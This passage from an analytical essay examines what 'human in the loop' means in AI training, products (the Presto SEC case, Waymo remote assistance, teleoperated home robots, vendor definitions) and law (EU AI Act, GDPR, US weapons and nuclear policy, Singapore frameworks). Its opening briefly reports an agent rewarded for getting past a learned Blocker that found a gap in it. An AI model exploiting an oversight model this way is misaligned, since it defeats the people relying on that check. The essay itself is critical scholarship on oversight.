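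Evidence supports parts of this cycle. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite findings that people prefer and trust AI models that flatter them. They argue that the complete cycle could occur, calling it a "potential" feedback loop, but they don't report measurements of an agent that became harder to oversee after training on careless approvals.

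The Road Runner experiment gives some support to one step. Mistakes in the human labels seem to have weakened the Blocker, since it improved after 20 minutes of corrections, and an agent rewarded for getting past it found a gap. But the agent was exploiting a model trained on people's decisions, not a tired person, and it wasn't writing persuasive summaries.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that developers can filter out bad approvals. They think training on people's preferences can work alongside oversight if someone checks the approvals against an independent measure of how well people review. Planted errors could provide that measure.

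### What happens to a rejected refund

Suppose a customer claims $350 for a broken vase, and the employee rejects the payment because the photo is fake. The rejection stops that payment, and the employee's reason may help the agent write a sensible reply. But when another customer sends the same photo tomorrow, the agent starts a new run with no record of the rejection.

For the rejection to train the agent, three more things have to happen. The shop has to log it in enough detail, since an order number marked "rejected" contains no information about fake photos. Somebody, or some rule, has to select it for the training data. A rule that kept only completed refunds, much as Gu and colleagues keep only successful attempts, would exclude it. The developers then have to train a new version on it and put that version into use. The shop could change the agent's behaviour without training by adding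 a warning about fake photos to its instructions, but somebody would still have to add it. Even in the study by Faas and colleagues, where tutors gave feedback every week, that feedback reached the assistant only once.

A correct rejection can also be a misleading label. If the customer has already got the money by phone, the employee is right to stop a second payment, but the vase may really have been broken. A model trained only on the refusal might too often treat claims for broken vases as invalid. The shop should therefore record the reason for each rejection and leave cases like this one out of the training data.

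Careless approvals are more serious. Suppose three of the 60 large claims each day are false, and the employee catches only one a day. Over 30 days, the shop pays 60 false claims, which costs $21,000 at $350 each, and its log marks 60 of the 90 false claims as genuine. If the shop trains the agent on that log, the agent may learn to accept similar claims, including any among the 940 smaller requests a day that no employee approves.

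The shop can reduce this risk by testing the employee with planted false claims before it trains on the employee's decisions. If the employee misses many of them, someone else should review the log first.

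## What product claims mean by a human in the loop

The shop put an employee at the refund agent's approval gate so that someone could refuse a refund. Companies also put people in an operating loop because the software can't do the job without them. Suppose the refund agent can't read photographed receipts, so a contractor types in the date and the price. Customers believe that the agent reads the receipts itself. Refunds stop if the contractor goes home, but a contractor who recognises a forged receipt can do very little about it, because the screen only has boxes for the date and the price.

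The contractor is a *hidden operator*, a worker the customer doesn't see who does part of a task sold as automated. This person is in the loop by Baum and Laux's causal test. A buyer who finds out about the contractor learns how little the software can do alone, but not whether anyone can stop a bad payment.

### Presto's order takers

Presto Automation sold restaurants a product called Presto Voice, which took drive-through orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, investigated how Presto had described the product. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings, which appear in the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

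Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto, although Presto's filings called it "our technology". Presto then began to install units with its own software. Between October 2022 and May 2023, it filed five registration statements, the documents that companies file when they offer securities, claiming that Presto Voice eliminated "human order taking". According to the SEC, the first version of Presto's own system worked like this:

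1. A customer spoke, and the software turned the speech into text.
2. The text appeared on the screen of a worker elsewhere, often in the Philippines or India.
3. The worker entered the order into the ordering system.
4. The software turned the confirmation into speech and played it to the customer.

A worker had to enter every order, because the software couldn't process one alone. In June 2023, Presto began testing at a few restaurants a more advanced version that could complete some orders by itself. Workers still entered about 70% of the orders at those restaurants until at least December 2023. Most of the other restaurants using Presto's own technology kept the original version.

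Presto's executives called these workers "HITL". In January 2022, as Presto started to develop its own software, one executive assured another that "with HITL" accuracy was "not a major concern". According to messages from the next day, Presto would switch to its own system once it had "nailed the HITL". The executives were using the term for labour that would make up for weak software. The workers had some influence over the result, since Presto later disclosed that they would "enter, review, validate and correct" orders. But the SEC describes no wider authority, such as the power to take a failing unit out of service.

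### How 0% became 95%

Presto told investors that its product completed more than 95% of orders without intervention. It called this figure the "non-intervention" rate and used the term interchangeably with "automated order completion". Presto counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. An order that a worker in the Philippines had typed from start to finish could therefore count as automated, even though both terms suggest that no person took part.

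Take 100 orders, and suppose that restaurant staff step in on five of them:

| | Original version | More advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that an off-site worker enters | 100 | 70 |
| Orders in which restaurant staff step in | 5 | 5 |
| Completed without restaurant staff | 95% | 95% |
| Completed without any person | 0% | 25% to 30% |

The last figure is a range because the two groups can overlap. If staff step in only on orders that an off-site worker has already entered, 30 orders involve no worker. If staff step in only on orders the software took alone, 25 orders involve no worker. The staff-only rate is the same for both versions, so it doesn't show the improvement Presto's engineers had made.

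In December 2023, Presto disclosed that the average non-intervention rate for its own technology was 85%, and that only certain restaurants reached 95%. The rate doesn't measure accuracy, because an order can go through without anyone intervening and still be wrong, as when a customer asks for fries and gets onion rings.

A restaurant manager might find the staff-only rate useful, since it helps show how many employees the drive-through needs. It is a poor guide for investors, because somebody has to pay the off-site workers. If each order takes one of them a minute, 1,000 orders a day require nearly 17 hours of work, and 10,000 require about 167. Software that took orders without human help would not add these wages as sales grew. The SEC cites an analyst covering Presto's shares who had understood the rates to count any human intervention. The analyst did not learn how much people did until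 a filing in November 2023.

Some Presto executives saw the problem much earlier. In October 2022, one warned colleagues not to mention an automation rate to customers, because the term implied "no supervision which isn't true". Three months later, another objected that Presto was advertising its results to investors without disclosing that the AI was doing "NONE of the work".

Presto corrected its filings between October and December 2023, after learning of the investigation. The case ended in January 2025 with a cease-and-desist order, which tells a company not to break the same rules again. In its announcement, the SEC (2025) said it imposed no civil penalty because of Presto's cooperation and remedial efforts. The order also mentions the company's financial condition. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares five months before the order.

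Presto's offence was selling securities while making untrue or misleading statements, not using people to take orders. Under the rule the SEC applied, negligence is enough. The same rule could presumably apply to a company that attracted investors by falsely claiming that staff reviewed every decision its AI made. It wouldn't directly help a restaurant that bought the product because of such a claim, since the rule concerns the sale of securities.

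Presto later made the absence of people a selling point. Verdict Foodservice, a trade news site, reported live tests of "Presto Voice with Pure AI", which "operates without humans-in-the-loop" and passes an order to restaurant staff only when it decides that it can't complete the order. A person can therefore still end up taking the order, so the claim is true only if it refers to hidden off-site workers. If no such workers take part, the share of orders completed without restaurant staff is the same as the share completed without anyone. For example, if staff take over 15 orders out of 100, both shares are 85%.

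### What a robotaxi's remote helper can do

Robotaxis also rely on people whom passengers don't see, though the companies now say so publicly. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote agents who answer specific requests for help from the automated driving system, which can use or reject their replies. Waymo adds that the agents don't monitor cars continuously and that its service doesn't rely on remote drivers. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

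The agents who answer questions from Waymo's cars have much less power than a safety driver, who can brake at any moment. If a car fails to detect a cyclist, the cyclist won't trigger a request for help, and an agent who isn't watching can't alert the car.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That ratio fits Waymo's statement that nobody monitors each car, but it doesn't show how often the cars need help. The fleet gave over 400,000 rides a week, or about 2,400 an hour. If an agent could answer a question in 30 seconds, 70 agents could answer 8,400 an hour, which is more than three per ride, but they could also get far fewer questions and spend most of the hour waiting.

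Senator Edward Markey, a critic of the industry, asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene. According to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose this. One combined rate could mislead, because it would mix trivial questions with serious ones, but the companies could report those separately. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell how much a robotaxi relies on human help, which the SEC's investigation eventually made public for Presto.

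"Remote assistance" also covers different degrees of control. At most of the seven companies, remote staff offer guidance or approval, while the car steers, brakes and accelerates itself. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators can take control and drive at up to 10 miles an hour. A passenger told only that a robotaxi had remote assistance wouldn't know whether the remote staff could drive the car or only give it guidance or approval.

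Waymo's distinction between advice and control is accurate about who steers, but a remote agent's answer can still determine what the car does. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an example from Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, in a preliminary account called *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody inside stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and asked remote assistance whether this was "a school bus with active signals". An agent replied "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past the bus, which is illegal in Texas. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

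The seven companies had all assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In Austin, the car stopped and requested help, then set off again after a person gave the wrong answer. Markey's office wonders whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driver's licence contributed, since half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local licence. Neither explanation seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan and Waymo puts the typical delay for its US centres at about 0.15 seconds each way, which should make little difference to a car that has already stopped. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

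Several companies told Markey that when a car can't reach its remote helper in time, it goes into a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over. Markey's office treats this as evidence that the cars depend on people, while the companies say the cars can perform all driving tasks safely without them. Both may be right, because a car that can stop safely by itself may still need a person's answer to finish the journey.

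### A remote worker in the living room

The robotics company 1X sells a humanoid home robot called NEO for $20,000. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) say in the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot*, that it "automates everyday chores", and that owners can schedule a company "Expert" to guide it through any chore it doesn't know. 1X's product page, *NEO*, similarly describes a robot that "works autonomously by default", with an Expert who can "remotely supervise its actions".

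Reporters described NEO's operation as closer to remote control than to what "guide" and "supervise" suggest, which is a robot doing the chore while a person watches. Merritt (2025) noted in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously in a trial with a Wall Street Journal reporter. For complicated jobs, a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset gets access to the robot's body and cameras. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* estimated that NEO could probably not manage a task of more than 30 seconds alone. These reports predate the first deliveries, which 1X planned for 2026, so they may understate what NEO can do now.

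The owner decides when these sessions take place. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the owner can also keep the robot out of parts of the home, and 1X's chief executive says that it can't pick up anything very heavy, hot or sharp. The Expert can therefore have full use of the robot's arms for an hour of laundry without having general authority over the robot. 1X says Experts work at scheduled times, so there may be nobody watching when NEO opens the front door by itself.

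1X says that the sessions also help the robot learn, which puts an Expert in both the operating loop and the training loop. When an Expert folds the owner's laundry, 1X also gets examples of how to fold it. This is much like the robot takeovers that Luo and colleagues used for training, but in a customer's home. An Expert can see the customer's bedroom, whereas Presto's workers saw the text of a food order. Customers therefore have a reason to know about the remote worker even if they don't care how advanced the software is.

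1X discloses the Expert, but buyers who read only the phrase "automates everyday chores" won't learn about this worker. Weave Robotics is more direct about its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0. New Atlas, a technology news site, quotes the company's description of the product as "a blend of autonomy and teleoperation", which means that a person may be operating the robot from elsewhere. Buyers still can't tell from this description how much of the folding the robot does itself.

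### When the person is the selling point

Presto wanted investors to think that no people took part. Companies that sell AI software to businesses more often advertise human involvement, because buyers worry about mistakes. In the opinion article *'Human-in-the-Loop' is the industry's most comfortable lie*, Gurtu (2026) calls the phrase the industry's "default safety claim". Gurtu argues that most vendors ship a dashboard that somebody could theoretically check, attached to a system that moves too fast for anyone to monitor.

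Gurtu runs Airrived, which sells a rival approach, and gives no count of vendors to support "most". The article also uses "human in the loop" inconsistently. Gurtu first says that genuine human-in-the-loop design needs approval gates, a detailed audit trail and a way to interrupt an action in progress. A few paragraphs later, the phrase means only that "a person must approve before anything happens". The power to interrupt is now part of the alternative Gurtu recommends, in which agents act alone within limits and people can stop them.

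The definitions that large companies publish, such as IBM's, have a similar problem. Stryker, in IBM's *What is human-in-the-loop?*, defines the phrase as active participation in the "operation, supervision or decision-making" of an automated system, and adds that people are involved "at some point in the AI workflow". Stryker says the benefits include being able to "pause or override automated outputs" and to catch errors before they cause harm. Stryker then explains how it works using three methods: labelling data for supervised learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and active learning. All three belong to the training loop, and none lets anyone pause or override anything once the system is running.

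A buyer could easily be misled by statements that are all true. Suppose a vendor tells the shop that its refund agent has a human in the loop, meaning only that staff labelled 5,000 cases. The shop's manager looks up the phrase on IBM's page and finds that labelling counts. The same page lists overriding outputs as a benefit, so the manager wrongly concludes that somebody can override the agent. The vendor's claim was true by IBM's definition, and IBM made no claim about this agent.

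Google's version combines all three loops. In *A human-in-the-loop approach to collaborating with gen AI*, Jana (2026) first describes a person who uses professional judgement to "refine output", then says that people also train AI models and test their performance. Jana compares the approach to an aircraft's autopilot, which "never has the final say" because a skilled and attentive pilot is always at the controls. Jana also says that not every output needs a full review, and that people should look harder when a decision is irreversible or affects many people. This advice is sensible, but it means that some outputs will get little or no review, which is hard to reconcile with the article's closing promise that "you're always in control".

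Jana adds that the reviewer can often be the person who created the output with AI. This is fine for a holiday newsletter, but for a refund it would mean that the only person checking the payment was the clerk who asked the agent to prepare it, which is weaker than a review by a colleague.

Salesforce's *How AI Support Keeps Humans In the Loop*, written for small businesses, defines "human in the loop" as human guidance "throughout the artificial intelligence lifecycle", with an expert who reviews and validates the output. Most of the examples fit the second half of this definition, since a person must approve the AI's output before it is used. The AI drafts an email and a salesperson edits and sends it, or the AI recommends a price and the team makes the final decision.

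Salesforce calls customer service the area where the human-in-the-loop model is "most clearly demonstrated". Its first example is AI agents that handle routine inquiries so that staff can deal with harder ones, and its second is drafts that staff check before sending. Salesforce applies the term to both, but the routine replies can go out unreviewed, like the refund agent's small payments.

The three definitions merge different things:

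| Company's page | Labelling and training | Checks on output | Authority over actions | What a buyer would probably infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM (Stryker) | Yes, in all three methods explained | Yes, as a benefit | Yes, as a benefit | Somebody can stop a harmful decision |
| Google (Jana) | Yes, along with testing | Yes, more for risky outputs | Suggested by the autopilot comparison | The user has the final say on everything |
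| Salesforce | Suggested by the word "lifecycle" | Yes, in most examples | Yes, for drafts and prices | Staff approve whatever customers receive |

In each case, readers are likely to infer that a human has authority over the system's actions, which is the strongest of the three assurances. Some of the examples on the pages support that inference, but not every arrangement they describe as "human in the loop" does. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing" partly for this kind of reassurance.

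### Narrow definitions that disagree

Some companies use the phrase more precisely. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, shows developers how to let users confirm an agent's actions, using the example of an agent that helps employees request time off. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* also covers approval and input while an agent runs. Its reasons for adding a person include safety, legal compliance, and also trust, because users "feel more confident" when they can approve critical actions. But that confidence doesn't guarantee protection, since the participants in Yan's experiment felt highly in control and still approved many actions that went beyond their tasks.

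Uber's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL)* uses the phrase in an equally narrow but different sense. It advertises a service in which a global workforce labels images, text and other data so that customers can train better models. Readers can tell from the context that these workers don't approve individual decisions, such as refunds. The phrase can mislead when a customer of such a service repeats it in its own advertising without the surrounding text about data annotation.

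Appen, which supplies training data, counts labelling, judging outputs and approving actions as human in the loop only if people's decisions feed back into the model. "The feedback path is what defines it", the company writes. The employee who approves large refunds would therefore count only if the shop also used the approvals to improve the agent. Under the definition that AWS gives its developers, approving the refunds is enough, whether or not the model learns from it.

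### The case for the companies

Not every broad definition of "human in the loop" is meant to mislead. People use the phrase for labelling, testing and approval, and an introductory page that left one of them out would be less accurate. Universities define it broadly too. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), covers systems in which people give guidance, correct errors or make final decisions. A small business reading about AI for the first time may also need the general idea more than the details of approval gates.

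A broad meaning of "human in the loop" is acceptable in a glossary but not in a claim about a particular product. A dealer who promised a removal company a "vehicle" and delivered a bicycle couldn't justify the sale by pointing out that a bicycle is a vehicle. A vendor knows whether its product has an approval gate and can say so in one sentence.

Hidden work can also become an honest service once the company discloses it. An article in The Robot Report, a robotics news site, argued that 1X should embrace remote operation and sell its NEO robot as a way for people to work at a distance. An operator could use the robot to clean a hotel room or help in a home for the elderly from miles away. The argument has some force, since a customer who wants a clean kitchen may not care whether a person or software controlled the robot that loaded the dishwasher. The proposal has conditions, including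 that 1X be open about when a person is in control and build strong privacy safeguards. Disclosed remote help can be good for robotaxi passengers too, because a car that gets help at a confusing junction may get them home sooner than one that simply pulls over.

Gurtu advises buyers to ask vendors to demonstrate the loop "live, mid-action, with something actually at stake". The refund shop could start a $350 payment in a test account and ask the vendor to have somebody stop it. That would show whether an override exists and how quickly it works, but not whether anyone will be watching during normal operation. To judge that, the shop would need to know how many people are on duty, how many actions each of them sees, and whether they work for the shop, the vendor or a contractor.

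Vendors can give this sort of information briefly. Salesforce notes in its article that the summary "was created with AI and reviewed by an editor". This identifies what the AI did, what the person did and the person's role, though not how carefully the editor read the summary.

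## What laws and policy texts mean by a human in the loop

The refund shop can ask a vendor to show what happens when nobody clicks, but courts and regulators have to start from the wording of a rule. It therefore matters whether the rule requires a person to consent, lets a person intervene or only expects a person to be present. The best-known binding rules on human control mostly avoid the phrase "human in the loop", but commentators still use it to explain them and sometimes add a meaning that the rules don't have.

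The opinion article *AI’s human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) calls a competent, trained "human in the loop" a crucial part of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, but illustrates the job with the contractors who grade answers for OpenAI. Those contractors work in the training loop, whereas the Act's rule on human oversight concerns people who watch a system while it is in use, so hiring graders does not help a company comply with it.

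### The European expert group's three terms

The loop vocabulary owes much of its place in European AI policy to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a group of outside experts wrote. The Commission's summary names three approaches to oversight without defining them. The guidelines themselves do define them, roughly as follows:

- **Human in the loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
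- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor its operation.
- **Human in command:** people can oversee everything the system does, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

The middle definition mixes design with operation. At the refund shop, it covers both the developer who chose the agent's tools before launch and the employee who watches today's payments. It doesn't specify that the person watching can stop anything. The guidelines put the power to override a decision under "in command" instead.

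The first definition only requires that a person be able to intervene in every cycle, so it includes systems where nobody has to approve each one. For example, an employee who has 30 minutes to veto each refund is in the loop by the expert group's definition but on the loop by Baum and Laux's. The experts added that intervention in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, so they weren't recommending it as a general standard.

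Two later texts cite the same guidelines but change the definition in opposite directions. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) credits the expert group with defining human in the loop as intervention "at every stage of the AI lifecycle". For an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day, the original wording means 1,000 chances a day to intervene, while half a dozen meetings over the life of the product could satisfy the new wording. Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, an analysis by the lawyer Krzysztof Wojdyło, makes the definition stricter by requiring somebody's conscious involvement before a process can finish.

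### Article 14 of the AI Act

The Act's main provision on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14* in its online edition of the law, doesn't contain the loop phrase. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or score borrowers. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this job must be able to:

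1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene, or stop the system safely.

Nothing on this list requires the overseer's consent, so the system can keep making decisions while the overseer is away. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Before the organisation using the system acts on a match, at least two competent people must each confirm it. This is the article's strictest rule, but EU or national law can waive it in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. It may therefore not protect some of the people whom a false match would harm most.

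These duties have not started yet. An amendment to the Act came into force on July 27, 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for systems covered through EU product-safety laws.

The Act also obliges providers to make oversight possible but, as Wojdyło points out, contains no sentence plainly obliging deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to carry it out. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and "assign human oversight" to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Read literally, the duty to assign oversight only specifies who should do it if anyone does. Wojdyło rejects that reading because it would defeat the purpose of the law, and this seems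 right, but still calls the missing sentence an essential defect.

How early a person must review a system's output depends on whether the result can be undone. Wojdyło's example is a system that monitors several thousand students during an online exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. Removed students can't get back the chance to sit the exam, so Wojdyło thinks a person must be able to examine each case before the removal. Suppose the system suspects 2% of 5,000 students during a three-hour exam. At three minutes each, the 100 cases take five hours to review, so two people can finish them during the exam. Wojdyło considers this realistic for exams but much harder for systems that run critical infrastructure. For outputs that are easy to reverse, Wojdyło would accept later checks on a selection of cases, such as those that people challenge.

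### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. The standard example is a fully automatic refusal of online credit. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

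A person can therefore be involved before or after the decision is made. If somebody takes a real part in making it, the decision isn't solely automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If nobody does and an exception covers the decision, the applicant can usually ask for a person to intervene afterwards.

In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused somebody a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency, which gave the applicant little detail when asked about the score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the probability that people would repay, while the bank made the decisions. But the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost every case. If calculating the score didn't count as a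 decision, the applicant would be unable to get an explanation of it, because the bank doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores and SCHUFA would not have to explain.

This is the boundary problem that Baum and Laux illustrate with a self-driving car. A bank clerk who signs every refusal is in the loop if the process is "granting a loan", but comes in after the process has finished if it is "producing a score". They mention the ruling and say their causal test can help frame the question of what counts as a decision in law, but can't settle it.

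### Which article protects a borrower better

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14 may protect people more than Article 22. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a person was part of the decision, and a clerk who approves everything is part of it. Under Article 14, the overseer must have been prepared and able to intervene.

A lender with 800 applications a day could use either arrangement. In the first, one clerk sees each score and must click to confirm the result, which leaves 36 seconds per applicant in an eight-hour day. In the second, the software decides by itself, but a trained supervisor reads the full files of the 40 most doubtful cases and can change the results before the letters go out. If the software is wrong about 20 applicants and 12 of them are among those 40, a good supervisor might correct the decisions for ten. Baum and Laux are right on these numbers, because the clerk,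 who sees only scores, cannot recognise any of the 20 errors.

But eight of the 20 are among the 760 applicants whose files the supervisor never opens. Article 14 gives them no way to ask for a person to step in. Article 22 may, because the lender's decisions are now solely automated. An applicant who knows that the software has confused them with a neighbour could then contest the refusal. The two articles help correct different mistakes, depending on whether the overseer or the applicant can spot the error. From December 2027 a lender of this kind will have to comply with both, because the Act lists scoring people's creditworthiness as high-risk.

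The comparison also depends on the least demanding reading of Article 22. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a company can't escape the article by "fabricating human involvement", and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The EDPS, the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, similarly defines oversight as active involvement that includes monitoring, evaluating the system's decisions and being able to intervene (EDPS, 2025). If courts follow the guidelines, the 36-second clerk fails under both articles, and the articles differ less than Baum and Laux's reading of the text alone suggests.

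Neither article covers every kind of human involvement in EU law. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), by the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto, distinguishes oversight of a running system, intervention when an automated decision fails, and review after a complaint. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the third kind. A platform can remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, qualified staff must be involved in the response. The reviewer can restore the post, though only after it has been offline for a while. This kind of review doesn't fit well into any of Baum and Laux's three ways of being on the loop, because their synchronous overseer acts before an output takes effect and their asynchronous one changes only later outputs.

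The refund agent would probably fall outside both articles even if the shop sold to Europeans, so the shop's approval gate would be voluntary. Customer refunds are not on the high-risk list, and a $350 refund for a vase is unlikely to affect anyone as seriously as a refused loan.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many people believe that the US military requires a human in the loop for its weapons, but that sentence doesn't mention a loop. It also doesn't specify how much judgement is appropriate or when somebody has to exercise it.

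DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the directive's more precise definitions. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input. This category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override. The Congressional Research Service adds the familiar labels, with a human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised ones, and "out of the loop" for other autonomous weapons.

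A person "in the loop" does not always have more control than a person "on the loop". "Fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous, and so as having a human in the loop, because an operator chooses the target, but the operator may have no way to call the missile back after launch. A sailor watching an automatic gun that defends a ship is only "on the loop" but can stop it between shots.

The directive also requires evidence from before deployment. According to the Department of Defense's summary, weapons must have shown suitable performance and reliability "under realistic conditions". A contractor therefore can't comply just by showing that a person is at the controls.

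The wording about judgement dates from 2012. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes in an annotated copy that the 2023 revision kept this wording, which has been central to the US position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, thinks loop vocabulary would not clear it up either, because it suited simple, linear systems and has "outlived its usefulness" for complex ones. DiNapoli adds that finding a place for people in or on the loop gives "some comfort" that they remain accountable.

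### Nuclear weapons

In the 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the US Department of Defense promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

In section 1638 of the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. Some reference pages quote this wording as putting "human in the loop" into law, though it doesn't use that phrase.

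Under the act's principle of positive action, a person has to do something to launch a missile, so an officer's silence isn't enough. The review's phrase "in the loop" is less clear, because it could include an officer who has ten seconds to object. But the act covers less than the review, because its principle applies to carrying out a decision, while the review also covers the information behind it. If an AI system wrongly reported 200 incoming missiles and the president, believing it, ordered a launch that officers carried out by hand, every step after the order would still have involved a positive human action. The act is also a statement of policy about what the use of AI "should not" do, and doesn't set a test that a particular system has to pass.

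### Singapore's two frameworks

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework* (2020) contains some of the clearest official definitions of the loop terms. With a human in the loop, the AI only gives recommendations or input, and no decision goes ahead without an affirmative human action, as when a doctor uses software to suggest diagnoses but makes the final choice. With a human "over the loop", the person supervises and can take control when something goes wrong, like a driver who changes the route planned by a navigation system. With a human "out of the loop", the AI has full control and nobody can override it.

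These definitions closely match the difference between a gate and a switch, apart from the extra preposition. Under the framework, a company chooses a level of human involvement by estimating how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. An online shop can recommend shoes without human involvement. For the refund agent, a wrong $2,000 payment would cost far more than a wrong $20 one, so requiring an employee's approval above a set limit fits this method well.

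Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) moves from labelling whole systems to marking particular actions. It advises companies to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval, for example before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments, or when the agent behaves unusually. Users can also set their own limits, such as a maximum purchase amount. One agent can therefore have several arrangements at once, as one driver did in Baum and Laux's example.

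The newer framework also warns that automation bias can make approval fail, and recommends training approvers and regularly auditing whether their oversight works. The refund shop's planted false claims would be one way to do such an audit.

### Medical devices

In 2021 the medical regulators of the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, a list of ten guiding principles. Under the seventh, where a model has a "human in the loop", developers should consider how people use it and whether they can interpret its output, and should focus on how well the person and the model perform together. The principle does not define the phrase or require a model to have a human in the loop.

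Suppose a scanner's software finds 90 of 100 tumours by itself, and a radiologist working alone finds 85. Together they might find 87 if the radiologist trusts the software too much on some scans and rejects its correct marks on others. A maker who reported the software's 90 and added that a radiologist checks every scan would imply that the two together find at least 90. Under the principle, the figure that matters is 87, which the maker can get only by testing people and software together.

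### The texts compared

| Text | Term | Loop | Must a person consent first? | What needs to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group (2019) | In the loop, on the loop, in command | Operating; "on the loop" also covers design | No, people only need to be able to intervene | Nothing binding |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not "solely" automated | Operating | Not always, because there are exceptions | Real human involvement, or an exception and its safeguards |
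| AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight | Operating | No, except for biometric matches | People can understand, override and stop the system |
| US Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Operating, after tests | Only if the weapon is semi-autonomous | Performance under realistic conditions |
| US defence act for 2025 | "Positive human actions" | Operating | Yes, to carry out a nuclear decision | No particular test |
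| Singapore (2020) | In, over or out of the loop | Operating | Yes, for "in the loop" | Reasons for the chosen level |
| Singapore (2026) | Approval at checkpoints | Operating | Yes, at the checkpoints | Audits of whether oversight works |
| Medical-device principles (2021) | "Human in the loop" | Operating | The principle doesn't specify | How well person and model perform together |

All eight texts are mainly about the operating loop. Labelling 5,000 cases by hand would not be enough for a company to satisfy any of them, although the company would have a human in the loop by IBM's definition.

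### When a nominal reviewer changes which rules apply

A vague requirement for human involvement does the most damage when meeting it also exempts an organization from a stricter rule. A lender whose decisions are solely automated needs an exception under Article 22 and usually has to give applicants a way to contest the result. If it hires a clerk who spends 36 seconds on each decision, it can claim that the article no longer applies. The applicants get the same decisions as before but may lose the right to challenge them.

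Wilson and colleagues consider this a serious loophole, because most uses of AI probably involve a person somewhere. The rest of the GDPR still applies to such decisions, including people's rights to see and correct their data, so they go too far when they suggest that the decisions have no GDPR protection. Their second example is a proposed EU directive on liability for AI, which left out systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to describe their products as having a human in the loop without further detail. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

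Courts can refuse to count a token review as human involvement. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a challenge by several drivers whose accounts Uber had shut down over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that this review was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as solely automated. The drivers had to go to court to establish this, and most people who receive an automatic refusal never find out how long anyone spent on their file.

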